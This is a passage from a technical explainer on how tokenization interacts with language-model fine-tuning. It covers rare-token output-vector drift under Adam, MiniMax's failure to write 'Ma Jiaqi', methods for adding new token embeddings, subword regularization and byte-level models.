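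The last two columns show repairs that need no retraining. Token healing removes the prompt's final token and has the model generate again, allowing only continuations that match the deleted text. Removing one token isn't always enough, which probably explains the weaker German result. ByteSampler considers every valid token sequence that covers the end of the prompt and has the model select among them. It needed an average of at most 1.2 extra model runs per prompt.

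The test used only prompts that end inside a token, so its accuracy figures don't reflect ordinary use. Chat systems mostly avoid the problem because a special marker separates the user's text from the reply. The problem mainly affects software that continues a text directly, such as code completion, where a programmer may stop typing at any point in a name.

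## What fine-tuning does to rare tokens and new combinations

A pretrained model continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, usually starting with example conversations (instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning). These datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining data, and many tokens in the vocabulary hardly occur in them. A model can then lose the ability to write a token that it still reads correctly.

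### The gradient of an absent token

As in pretraining, the output vector of a token that never occurs only moves away from the model's final internal vectors. Let $h_i$ be the internal vector at position $i$ of the fine-tuning text, and $p_i(t)$ the probability that the model gives the absent token $t$ there. Summed over all positions, a plain training step of size $\eta$ changes the output vector $u_t$ by

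$$\Delta u_t = -\eta \sum_i p_i(t)\,h_i.$$

In a later context with internal vector $h$, the token's score $u_t \cdot h$ therefore changes by $-\eta \sum_i p_i(t)\,(h_i \cdot h)$. The score falls most in contexts that resemble those where $t$ was plausible but another token came next. If $t$ is part of a singer's name, those contexts might be sentences about other singers.

The input embedding of a token absent from the fine-tuning data gets no gradient, so it changes at most by shrinking a little through weight decay. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?* that instruction tuning normally computes the loss only on answer tokens. A token that occurs only in users' questions can therefore get a gradient on its input embedding, but it is never a prediction target, so nothing offsets the updates that push its output vector away from the model's hidden states.

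The push looks harmless at first, because a rare token's probability is tiny and the push weakens as the probability falls. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, explain why it isn't. Most language models train with an optimizer called Adam, which changes each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

plus weight decay. Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is the gradient's typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, by default $10^{-8}$. When the gradient always points the same way, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ have the same size and nearly cancel. A steady gradient of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ produces a step of about 83% of $\eta$, and one 20,000 times larger produces a step of almost exactly $\eta$. An absent token's gradient is very small but steady, so Adam moves its output vector almost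 as fast as the vectors of tokens that the data does contain.

To measure this damage, Han and colleagues trained several open models on 40 million tokens of Korean and recorded how much their loss rose on English text and code. They then repeated the training with some parameters frozen. Freezing the entries of the output vectors with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the rise in five models, without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing the corresponding entries of the input embeddings changed the rise by at most 1.5% in the four models with separate input and output tables. In a sixth, smaller model, training broke down at the chosen learning rate and freezing didn't help.

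The models forgot more when the new data lacked more of the old vocabulary. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Han and colleagues computed what share of the tokens in the old kinds of text occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. The share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 nats, respectively. Mathematics, code and Korean ranked in the same order in the other two models they tested, although the size of the rise differed.

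The output vectors mattered far less in fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of English instructions much closer to the models' original data. Freezing all of them removed only 0.3% of the forgetting in one Pythia model and 2.7% in another. But these figures are averages over ordinary text, so a model could lose dozens of rare names without changing them much.

An older experiment links the push more directly to rare tokens. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, trained small models from scratch and separated the gradient of a rare token's output vector into three parts. One pulls the vector towards contexts where the token is correct, and the others push it away from contexts where the next token is a common one or another rare one. When they switched off the push from contexts with common tokens, perplexity on rare tokens fell by a factor of almost ten. (Perplexity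 is $e$ raised to the average loss.)

The proposed method only weakens the push, more so for rarer tokens. It lowered perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.5. The model's text contained 345 different rare tokens, up from 91, compared with 300 in the human-written text. The experiment shows that the push can keep a model from using rare tokens, but it doesn't show forgetting, because these models had never been good at them.

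### Tied and frozen vectors

In a tied model, which uses one table for input and output, the input embedding of a token absent from the fine-tuning data still changes, because it is also the token's output vector. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, report that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied and those with 8 billion or more are not. Gemma models are tied, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are not.

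Lopardo and colleagues also found that gradients from the output side dominate updates to the shared table early in pretraining. After a linear mapping, one model's tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the output table of a comparable untied model and 0.53 to that model's input table. When a token is missing from the fine-tuning data, its whole gradient comes from the output side. Fine-tuning might therefore make a tied model worse at both handling the token as input and predicting it as output, but their experiments cover pretraining and don't test this.

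Absent tokens can also become hard to tell apart. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that under ordinary gradient descent with weight decay $\lambda$, the distance between the output vectors of two absent tokens changes at each step by a factor of at most

$$1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p,$$

where $r$ is the greatest length of the internal vector and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives either token. Once the model has learned to give both tokens a very low probability, the factor is below 1 and the vectors move together. They saw the same convergence in small models trained with a version of Adam.

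Lazić and colleagues then tested how this affects a model's output. They trained small tied models on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A. B?", in which every symbol is one token, and tested them with symbols that had never occurred in training. The models failed even when only one symbol was new. In their written reasoning, they often skipped the new symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. Models whose table stayed frozen at its random starting values could handle new symbols, but freezing made models clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

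Gemma 3's developers reserved 99 tokens that never occur in training. The average similarity between their vectors is 0.78 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.24 in the 27-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for ordinary tokens. These similarities were slightly higher before instruction tuning, so tuning didn't cause them. Tuning did bring some other tokens closer together in the smallest model, including pieces of HTML and non-Latin scripts, which were probably rare in the tuning data. Lazić and colleagues doubt that this had much effect on the model's abilities.

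Freezing a pretrained output table during fine-tuning is a different matter from freezing a random one, because the vectors are already good. It stops them from drifting, but the token's score can still fall. For small changes,

$$\Delta(u_t \cdot h) \approx \Delta u_t \cdot h + u_t \cdot \Delta h.$$

Freezing the table sets the first term to zero but not the second, because the rest of the model can still learn to produce internal vectors that give the token a lower score.

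LoRA, a popular and inexpensive way to fine-tune, trains small additions to a model's matrices and normally leaves the output table unchanged. A small Qwen model trained on Korean with LoRA forgot only 12% less than with full fine-tuning, and learned 27% less Korean. When Han and colleagues also trained the output table at the same learning rate, the loss on old text rose by 2.82 nats instead of 0.12. That rate was ten times the one they used for full fine-tuning, so the comparison exaggerates the usual danger. Developers who train the output table alongside LoRA should still be careful.

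### The name that MiniMax's model couldn't write

*Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?*, published by the Chinese company MiniMax in May 2026, is an unusually detailed account of one such failure. Users had noticed that the company's M2-series models could output the singer Ma Jiaqi's boy band and debut date but not his name as the band's leader. The tokenizer splits his name into "Ma" and "Jiaqi", and the second token covers two Chinese characters that rarely occur together elsewhere.

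The model had learned the token "Jiaqi" before fine-tuning. MiniMax first suspected that the token had been under-trained from the start, perhaps because the tokenizer had changed after pretraining, but its input embedding had a normal length, and its closest neighbours were the names of other celebrities and the separate tokens for "Jia" and "qi". The pretrained model also wrote the name correctly when given two similar questions with answers and then asked for the leader of Ma's band. The fine-tuned model failed on the same prompt.

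The company then searched its fine-tuning data and found the token in fewer than five samples. The input embeddings had barely changed during fine-tuning, but the output vector for "Jiaqi" had changed more than almost any other in the vocabulary. Its neighbours were mostly personal names before fine-tuning, but afterwards they included markers for tool calls and fragments of badly encoded text.

MiniMax measured the same change for all 200,064 tokens, using the cosine similarity between each output vector before and after fine-tuning:

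| Tokens | Number | Mean similarity | Share below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 200,064 | 0.984 | 4.9% |
| Japanese | 8,787 | 0.950 | 29.7% |
| Arabic | 6,082 | 0.982 | 4.4% |
| Chinese | 38,900 | 0.986 | 3.9% |
| Russian | 3,928 | 0.987 | 3.7% |
| English and other Latin script | 133,798 | 0.986 | 3.5% |
| Korean | 3,919 | 0.981 | 3.3% |

Some of the largest changes were in tokens seldom used in chat, such as LaTeX commands, Wikipedia template codes and Chinese spam phrases. But over 40% of the most changed tokens were everyday Japanese expressions, which rarely appeared in the fine-tuning data. MiniMax saw this as a possible explanation for an older complaint that its models sometimes mixed other languages into Japanese answers.

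When the model couldn't write a token, it often wrote a related one. Asked to repeat the Chinese word for "painless abortion" three times, it wrote the word for "abortion" three times. It replaced the word for "land tax" with one for "advantage" that shares its first character. In Japanese, it replaced *kichinto* ("properly") with the near-synonym *chanto*, and the word for "amazing" with the word for "cute". Many of these replacements make sense in context, so they would be easy to miss in ordinary use.

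To fix this, MiniMax shuffled the whole vocabulary, cut it into lists of about 8,000 tokens, and made about 500 conversations in which the user asks the model to repeat a list and the model does so. Each token was then the correct next token at least 20 times. With these conversations added to the fine-tuning data, no output vector fell below a similarity of 0.97. The new model passed 13 of 16 test cases, including the question about Ma's band, while the old one passed 4.

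On one Japanese prompt, the share of answers containing Russian characters fell from 47% to 1%, and on another from 5% to 1%. It is unclear whether answers to a Korean prompt improved, because MiniMax gives two figures for the share of the old model's answers that contained Chinese characters, 49% in its table and 30% in its text. The new model's share was 38%. With 100 answers per model, either difference could be chance. MiniMax suspects that the Korean problem comes from training samples that mix Korean and Chinese, which would fit the small drift of the Korean tokens.

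The 16 cases consisted largely of known failures and badly drifted tokens, so 4 out of 16 is no estimate of how often the old model failed in general. It also wrote Ma's name correctly when the user asked for an introduction to him by name. It failed when it had to supply the name itself. (With "land tax" and the other repeated words, it failed even though they were in the prompt.)

MiniMax's explanation fits the gradients well, but its repair doesn't prove that the output vectors caused the failures, because the extra conversations trained the whole model and gave it practice at copying. A more direct test would be to put the old output vectors back into the fine-tuned model, though that might not work even if the explanation is right. Han and colleagues found that the output vectors of absent tokens drift largely in one common direction, but removing this shared drift after training reversed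 less than 5% of the forgetting, because other changes in the same vectors had come to compensate for it.

Preventing the drift during training works better. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output table alone. A typical output entry then moves less than a thousandth as far, while frequently trained entries are less affected. The change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, usually without slowing the learning of Korean. In a small Qwen model, it removed 70%, mixing 1% of text like the original data into the Korean removed 28%, and doing both removed 80%.

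### From whole tokens to shared fragments

"Jiaqi" is part of a name and has a single token of its own. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily harm ordinary split words in the same way, because their fragments usually occur in other words too. Even if the fine-tuning data never contains "encodified" (\_enc + od + ified), training regularly pulls the output vector for "od" towards contexts where "od" is correct, as long as other words in the data contain that token. Sharing a fragment among many words makes its meaning ambiguous, but it may also keep the fragment's output vector from drifting.

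Fine-tuning may still make a combination of tokens less likely. If the data contains "encodings" several times, the correct token after "\_enc" is "odings" each time. Training raises the probability of "odings" at that point and lowers that of "od". The model could become less likely to write "od" after "\_enc" while remaining able to write it elsewhere.

The setup of *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers a simple way to see this. It considers an artificial language in which the fine-tuning data leaves out some of the ways a unit can be expanded, so certain combinations disappear. In one part of the analysis, the internal vectors are fixed, each kind of context $h$ has its own vector at right angles to the others, and only the output weights change. It follows that one gradient step changes the score of token $y$ in context $h$ in proportion to

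$$\pi_h\,\bigl(q_h(y) - p_h(y)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_h$ is how often the context occurs in the fine-tuning data, $q_h(y)$ is how often $y$ follows it there, and $p_h(y)$ is the model's current probability for $y$. If $y$ no longer follows $h$, its score in that context falls, however common $y$ is in other contexts. If $h$ itself never occurs, the score doesn't change. In a real model, contexts overlap, so changes in one will spill over into others.

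The danger to "encodified" would then come from related words such as "encodings", which start the same way but continue differently. All of this is inference from the gradients. None of the studies discussed here measured the probability of rare split words before and after fine-tuning.

A test could start with the strings just above and below the vocabulary cutoff, which Lesci and colleagues used because they are about equally common. Researchers would remove a few hundred of these words, some whole-token and some split, from the fine-tuning data. One version of the data would keep many other words with the same fragments, a second would keep none, and a third would keep them except for those with the same first fragment. Before and after fine-tuning, researchers would measure the probability the model assigns to each removed word, and to each of its fragments, in sentences that call for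 that word.

If sharing protects fragments, the split words should lose less than the whole-token words in the first version and about as much in the second. If fine-tuning damages the combination of fragments, most of the loss in the first version should occur at the second fragment, and that loss should shrink in the third version. Repeating the tests with a frozen output table would show how much of the loss comes from drifting output vectors.

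In the closest experiment, a small one, Lazić and colleagues also gave their logic models symbols made of several letters, with each letter a token. Every letter had occurred in training, but the test symbols were new combinations. The models handled these symbols well if they were no longer than the ones in training. With one extra letter, accuracy dropped, often because the model cut the symbol short. Models trained on symbols of up to four or five letters also did worse on these longer symbols when two symbols in a puzzle began with the same letters.

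A model can write new combinations of familiar tokens, at least when it can copy them from the prompt, but it has more trouble with combinations that begin with the same tokens. The models tested were trained from scratch on artificial puzzles, so the result is only weak evidence of what a pretrained model forgets.

### Unseen words in a classification benchmark

There is more evidence on whether a fine-tuned model can understand a word that was missing from its fine-tuning data. *Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this with three tasks. The model has to decide whether a definition fits a word, whether a word contains a particular kind of word formation (inflection, derivation or compounding), or whether two words are related in meaning.

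They sorted the test words by how the tokenizer splits them. A split counts as "morphological" if its pieces match the word's morphemes or combinations of them, with one mismatch allowed, and as "alien" if two or more pieces don't match. For example, "clerking" is morphological when split as clerk + ing and alien when split as cler + king. Their program did the sorting, and its labels matched those of two linguists on 98% of 300 splits.

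These are the percentages of correct answers in the first two tasks, for the larger version of each model:

| Model | Definitions: whole word | Definitions: morphological | Definitions: alien | Word formation: whole word | Word formation: morphological | Word formation: alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 86.1 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| BERT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 82.3 |
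| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 91.5 | 85.6 | 78.4 |
| DeBERTa | 95.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 84.8 |

Morphological splits did better than alien ones in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 7 points on definitions and 3 to 7 points on word formation. On definitions, the gap between whole words and either kind of split word is at least 18 points. Whole words are far more common, and the study reports no matching for frequency, so most of that gap may come from what the models learned about the words in pretraining. The same problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of split, though probably less.

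Hofmann and colleagues avoided it by splitting the same words in two ways, and found gains of at most 3.7 points of F1. Their tasks were different, but the true effect of an alien split may well be closer to their figures.

In the third task, accuracy was surprisingly lower for pairs of whole words than for pairs of split words. Averaged over the smaller versions of the four models, it was 75.4% when both words were whole, 77.7% when both had alien splits, and 89.6% when both had morphological splits. Batsuren and colleagues suggest that split words carry more information in this task. The groups may also have differed in difficulty, and pairs with two morphological splits made up only 4% to 8% of about 1,100 test pairs.

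The word-formation task is informative in another way. Every test word contained at least one token, by GPT-2's tokenizer, that hadn't occurred in the fine-tuning data. The models still classified most of the words correctly, even those with alien splits. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning leaves the input embeddings of absent tokens almost untouched. (The other models split words differently, so for them some of these pieces may not have been new.)

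Fragments can also mislead a fine-tuned model. Batsuren and colleagues took a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and replaced "jogs" and "jogging" in its test sentences with "embogs" and "shogging", invented words that they also chose for their alien splits. The model still concluded, with a probability of 0.84, that if a woman "embogs", a person is "shogging". It may have relied on the endings that the two words share or on the rest of the sentence, but it can't have understood the words themselves.

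### Why DreamBooth looked for rare tokens

Fine-tuning can also give a string a new meaning, and developers of image generators have to choose which string to use. *DreamBooth*, a 2022 method, fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of, say, one dog, with captions of the form "a [V] dog". The identifier [V] should come to stand for that particular dog, so that users can request new pictures of it in other places.

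A random string of letters can be a poor identifier, even though it has no meaning, because a tokenizer may split it into common letters that the model already has strong associations with, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. DreamBooth therefore searches the vocabulary for rare tokens and builds the identifier from them. According to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024), the identifier contains one to three such tokens.

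The reasoning matches the weighted average described earlier for a fragment's vector. A handful of captions can barely change what the model has learned about a common letter from millions of others, but they can change a rare token more because it has few earlier uses. Under-training therefore helps when a string needs a new meaning, though it harms rare words that already have one.

DreamBooth's developers didn't publish their code, so it isn't clear how rare a token had to be. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* notes that the earliest public implementation used "sks". *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) gives a more exact rule. Its researchers counted how often each of the 49,408 tokens in their vocabulary appeared in 200,000 image captions, and chose one that appeared about five to ten times, consisted of letters, and wasn't part of any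 longer token.

A model can learn a rare identifier from its training captions and still combine it poorly with other words. Pang, Yin and colleagues, who introduced AttnDreamBooth in 2024, report that DreamBooth often overlooks the learned subject when a new prompt combines it with other things. With Textual Inversion, which learns a vector for a new token, the subject instead dominates. They attribute both problems to how the methods learn to fit the identifier's embedding to the rest of the prompt.

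This is weaker evidence about split words than the language experiments provide. The choice of rare tokens rests mainly on an argument about prior associations, and an image generator only takes the identifier as input and does not have to generate it as text.

### Instruction tuning and unusual splits

So far, fine-tuning has mostly done harm. Zheng and colleagues found a case where it helps a great deal. They gave instruction-tuned models ordinary questions in unusual splits, either chosen at random or broken into single characters, and compared the results on 20 benchmarks with those for the canonical tokenization. The figures show how much of its normal performance each model kept:

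| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Performance generally fell as the pieces got smaller, but a different split helped on a few tasks that depend on individual characters or digits. For example, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right instead of the left.

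By contrast, when Zheng and colleagues gave questions split into characters to models that had only been pretrained, the answers were full of misspellings and repetitions, such as "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of the words in the answers were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Some answers still fitted the question, so the models had evidently understood part of it. In both model families the researchers followed through training, most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

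Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways to find which feature of the training mattered. With the normal procedure, 79% of the words in its answers were on the list. The model stayed robust when the question's tokens also counted towards the loss, and when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the usual chat markers. The share fell to 7% when they removed all markers between question and answer, and to 18% when they kept the markers but cut ordinary answers in two and presented the first half as the question. Robustness seems to require both a clear boundary between question and answer and training on answers that don't simply continue the text before them.

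A further test suggests why. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat an oddly split word in its correct form 90.8% and 92.0% of the time. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correct word in an unusual split, they scored close to chance, at 48.2% and 55.8%. Both versions could recognize the word but tended to treat its split as a spelling mistake. The pretrained model apparently carried on in the same misspelled style, while the tuned one had learned to answer in normal English whatever the question looked like.

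These results are encouraging for reading new combinations, because a strong tuned model still recovers most words when random splits combine familiar tokens in ways it never saw in training. But most words in these benchmarks are common, so the model knows them well from their usual tokens. It has less knowledge of rare technical terms to draw on.

The tuned models read unusual splits but answered in canonical ones, and Zheng and colleagues stress that models remain very unlikely to produce a non-canonical split. However, neither the benchmark scores nor the repetition test measures whether fine-tuning has made a model less likely to write the canonical fragments of a rare word such as "encodified".

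## New word vectors, varied splits and byte-level models

If splitting harms a rare word, giving the word its own token should help. Developers can do this without retraining the whole model by adding the word to the vocabulary, along with an input embedding and an output vector. The tokenizer then uses the new token in place of the old fragments. Good values for the two vectors are hard to find, because random ones contain no information about the word and ordinary training offers few examples to improve them.

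### Averaging the fragments

The simplest method is to average the embeddings of the word's fragments. If the tokenizer splits "palatable" into \_pal + at + able, with embeddings $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, the new embedding is

$$e_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3).$$

Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, tested this by adding biomedical terms to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They left the rest of each model unchanged and prompted each one to define the new tokens. A larger model judged 95.8% of the definitions correct when the word was split into its original fragments, but only 18.6% when it was a single token with an averaged embedding.

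The models evidently had the information they needed, but most of it wasn't in the fragments' embeddings. The studies of detokenization found that the layers above have to combine the fragments into a word, and averaging the embeddings skips that step.

### Copying the effect of the fragments

Token Distillation looks for an embedding that affects the rest of the text in the same way as the fragments do. It runs the model on a passage containing "palatable" twice, once with the three fragments and once with the new token. It then compares the internal vectors at the positions after the word and adjusts the new embedding $e^*$ to bring them closer:

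$$\min_{e^*}\ \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\lVert h_i(e^*) - h_j\rVert^2.$$

$M$ pairs each later position $i$ in the shortened text with the position $j$ of the same token in the original. $h_j$ is the model's internal vector at position $j$ in the original text, and $h_i(e^*)$ is its internal vector at position $i$ in the shortened text, computed with the new embedding $e^*$. The rest of the model does not change. The method uses at most 25 passages of 50 tokens for each word, and processes 2,500 new tokens on one GPU in under ten minutes.

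These are the averages for the eight models:

| Embedding of the new token | Biomedical tests | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original fragments) | 66.5 | 95.8% |
| Random | 57.5 | 0.1% |
| Average of the fragments | 60.8 | 18.6% |
| Trained on next-token prediction | 63.0 | 59.4% |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4% |
| Token Distillation plus some next-token training | 64.7 | 83.3% |

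Token Distillation worked clearly better than averaging, but the original fragments worked better than both. This is evidence against the idea that splitting makes models misread technical terms, at least for these words. Dobler and colleagues chose words that occur often in the benchmarks, and the models could already define nearly all of them from their fragments.

The method is also limited because it copies the model's own internal vectors, so it can't be expected to add much that the model hasn't already learned about the word. It might remove a problem caused by splitting, but it doesn't make up for how rarely the model saw the word in training.

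The practical benefit is that the same text takes fewer tokens. In one experiment, Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral 7B's vocabulary, which cut the number of tokens in Arabic tests by 36%. Accuracy fell from 47.4% to 44.2%, then rose to 47.5% after further training of the embedding tables and the first and last layers. The model with the original tokenizer reached 46.9% after the same training.

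An older approach is to train a separate network to predict embeddings, as Schick and Schütze did for BERT in 2019. Their network took a word's letters and some sentences containing it, and was trained to reproduce the embeddings of frequent words. Its predictions substantially improved BERT's answers about rare words, which suggests that the sentences contained more information than BERT had used.

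ZeTT, a recent method of this kind, averaged 65.0 on the biomedical tests across the three models that had a trained network available, compared with 65.9 for Token Distillation. ZeTT produces each new embedding faster, but it requires training a network for each model first.

### Why output vectors need separate treatment

A good input embedding lets the model read the new token. To write it, the model also needs an output vector that scores highly just before the word should appear, and averaging is a poor way to get one. If $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the output vectors of the three fragments of "palatable", the new token's score is

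$$u_{\text{new}}\cdot h = \tfrac{1}{3}(u_1\cdot h + u_2\cdot h + u_3\cdot h).$$

Just before "palatable", the model's final vector $h$ should give "\_pal" a high score. It will usually give "at" and "able" low scores because they continue a word that hasn't started yet, and this lowers the average. Copying the output vector of "\_pal" instead can make the new token's score too high, because the new token would always be exactly as probable as "\_pal", even where the right word is "pal".

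Token Distillation can't supply the output vector either, because the original model it copies never outputs the new token. Developers can train the output vector on next-token prediction, or use the new token only in the input and have the model keep generating the word in fragments. The second option doesn't help a model that has trouble producing the word.

Tied models add a further risk. In Llama 3.2 3B, Token Distillation produced one new embedding so long that the model wrote that token constantly, and none of the model's definitions were correct. Adding some next-token training raised the share of correct definitions to 79.5%. The instruction-tuned version is also tied but didn't have this problem.

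Training must also leave the original tokens' embeddings unchanged. When Dobler and colleagues trained all the embeddings on passages full of new tokens, the average biomedical score was 59.8, lower than with simple averaging, because the training had damaged the original embeddings.

### Using words that the model already rebuilds

Tokens2Words, the method that Kaplan and colleagues built on their "inner lexicon" findings, produces both vectors at once. It looks for the earliest layer $l$ at which the model can repeat a split word from the vector at its last fragment, $h_w^{(l)}$. Two learned rotations then turn this vector into an input embedding and an output vector:

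$$e_w = T_l^{\text{in}}\,h_w^{(l)}, \qquad u_w = T_l^{\text{out}}\,h_w^{(l)}.$$

The rotations are computed from tokens already in the vocabulary, whose internal vectors and correct results are both known. Words that the model can't repeat don't get a token.

Mehta and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B in 14 languages, choosing new words from as few as 1,000 passages in each and then fine-tuning only the embeddings. In several languages with non-Latin scripts, the model scored about 20 points higher with Tokens2Words than with simpler ways of setting the new vectors. In languages with the Latin alphabet, averaging the fragments worked best, probably because Latin-script fragments are long enough to carry some meaning, while a fragment of an Odia word may be less than a letter. Tokens2Words also did poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, where the internal vectors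 are probably worse.

Mehta and colleagues' FragMend also adds parts of words. When the model processes "Layla" (L + ay + la), it first assembles "Lay", so FragMend can make "Lay" a token. From 1,000 passages, FragMend found two to three times as many new tokens as Tokens2Words, and in languages such as Burmese it increased the savings in text length by up to three times. Accuracy was usually a little lower than with Tokens2Words. FragMend's main contribution is therefore shorter text, and most of the evidence for the 20-point gain comes from Tokens2Words.

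A word part can occur in many words and have a different internal vector in each. FragMend uses the vector from the word in which the model assembled the part in the earliest layer. It also rejects parts shorter than three characters, which was the most important choice in its design. With this rule, accuracy on a reading test rose from 55.0% to 68.2% in Gujarati and from 49.0% to 62.5% in Odia.

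Mehta and colleagues introduced the rule because adding short tokens can make the tokenizer split some words into more pieces. But the rule changed the total number of tokens by only about 1%. The ambiguity of short tokens could explain more of the improvement, since a very short token appears in many unrelated words and no single vector suits them all.

Accuracy also depends on which tokens are added. The usual way to extend a vocabulary is to continue BPE on text in the new language, which favours frequent strings whether or not the model can already assemble them. This gave lower accuracy than Tokens2Words when both methods shortened the text by a similar amount, even with averaged embeddings in both.

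### Building "walked" from "walk"

Giving every word its own token fills up the vocabulary, and many of the words already in it are forms of one another. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, found 24,600 English words among the tokens of GPT-4's tokenizer, including separate entries for words like "walk", "Walk", "walks" and "walked". Grouping related forms left 14,300 base words. Combined with the endings, prefixes and capital letters that distinguish those forms, the base words could also represent 98,000 words that the tokenizer currently splits.

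Vocab Diet replaces the separate entries with sums. To get a vector for the past tense, it takes all the pairs $(w, b)$ in which both the past-tense form $w$ and the base word $b$ have their own tokens, and averages the difference between their embeddings:

$$t_{\text{past}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(w,b)\in R}(e_w - e_b), \qquad e_{\text{walked}} \approx e_{\text{walk}} + t_{\text{past}}.$$

$R$ is the set of pairs. A second set of vectors works the same way for output, where the score of "walked" is the score of "walk" plus the score of the past tense.

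To check whether a model understands these sums, Reif and colleagues gave them to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and used the repetition test from the detokenization studies. The table shows how often the intended word could be read from at least one of the first ten layers:

| Change to the base word | Words with their own token | Words that the tokenizer splits |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 89% | 85% |
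| Plural noun | 96% | 56% |
| "-ing" form | 93% | 34% |
| Past tense | 81% | 29% |
| Derivation ("un-", "re-", "-er", "-al" and others) | 45% | 3% |

The method often works for capitals and plurals, even when the model has never received the whole word as one vector. It fails for derived words, which are the compositional terms that a tokenizer is likely to split. One reason may be the small number of examples in the vocabulary. The vector for "un-" was an average over only three word pairs. Derivation may also change meaning less predictably than grammatical changes do, in which case more examples wouldn't be enough.

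For the finished system, Reif and colleagues therefore left out all derived words, along with any other split words that failed the test. They removed about 10,000 tokens from Llama 3 and trained only the new vectors, on about 5 million tokens of text. The average score on nine tests fell from 62.9 to 62.1, and generation slowed by 0.8%. The score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell further, from 66.5% to 58.2%. The largest gain, 6.9 points on HellaSwag, was measured on a shortened version of the test, so it may be partly chance. Across the models and languages they tested, the method removed up to 10% of the vocabulary.

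They also compared models with different vocabulary sizes. Models with 8,000 to 10,000 English words in their vocabularies had more regular vectors for word endings than models with about 40,000. The models differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if models learn less about what related words have in common when each word has its own token. A bigger vocabulary might then make new combinations harder to process, even as it reduces the number of words that need splitting.

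### Training on varied splits

Another fix keeps the vocabulary but varies how the tokenizer splits each word during training. Kudo's subword regularization picks a split at random, favouring those to which the unigram method assigns a high probability. BPE-dropout randomly skips some merges. StochasTok starts from the usual tokens and randomly breaks some of them into smaller ones.

This could help with merge residues such as "societ" in the toy corpus. If the tokenizer sometimes skips the last merge when it encodes "society", it produces "societ" + "y", and the model gets examples of "societ". The new word "societal", which splits into "societ" + "al", would then start with a fragment the model has seen in training.

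Varied splits should also help with unfamiliar ones such as \_advance + d, which Llama 2 misread. They can't do much about rarity, because a word with 20 occurrences still has only 20, and the model now sees them split in several different ways.

Kudo reported consistent improvements in translation, with the largest gains for small training sets and for text unlike the training data. It's harder to say how much a current large model would gain from training on varied splits. The best model that Zheng and colleagues tested already coped well with random splits without special training, so such training could improve its reading only a little, at least for common words.

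Random splits also have costs. They make the training text longer, and they spread a word's probability over several sequences of tokens:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{s \in S(w)} P(s \mid c),$$

where $S(w)$ is the set of all the ways to split $w$. If the model gives "hello" a probability of 0.010 as one token and 0.002 as "he" + "llo", the word's probability is 0.012, and a program that checks only the usual split will underestimate it. Random splits make experiments harder to repeat as well. For this reason, *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers for small Romanian language models, used fixed splits throughout.

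### Letting the model find its own units

A model that reads and writes bytes has only 256 units. Nearly all of them are extremely frequent, so under-trained fragments mostly disappear. But the units are as ambiguous as they can be, since the byte for "e" can appear in almost any word. Byte-level models therefore test how well a network can handle ambiguous units.

Byte-level models have to process longer sequences than subword models. Gigant and colleagues measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token in English web text with Llama 3's tokenizer, so a plain byte model has to process almost five times as many positions. To shorten the sequence, many designs group the bytes inside the model.

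*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, a model that learns how to group bytes at the same time as it learns everything else.

1. A small encoder reads the bytes and computes a vector $\hat{x}_t$ at each position. It uses a type of layer that is cheaper than attention on long sequences.
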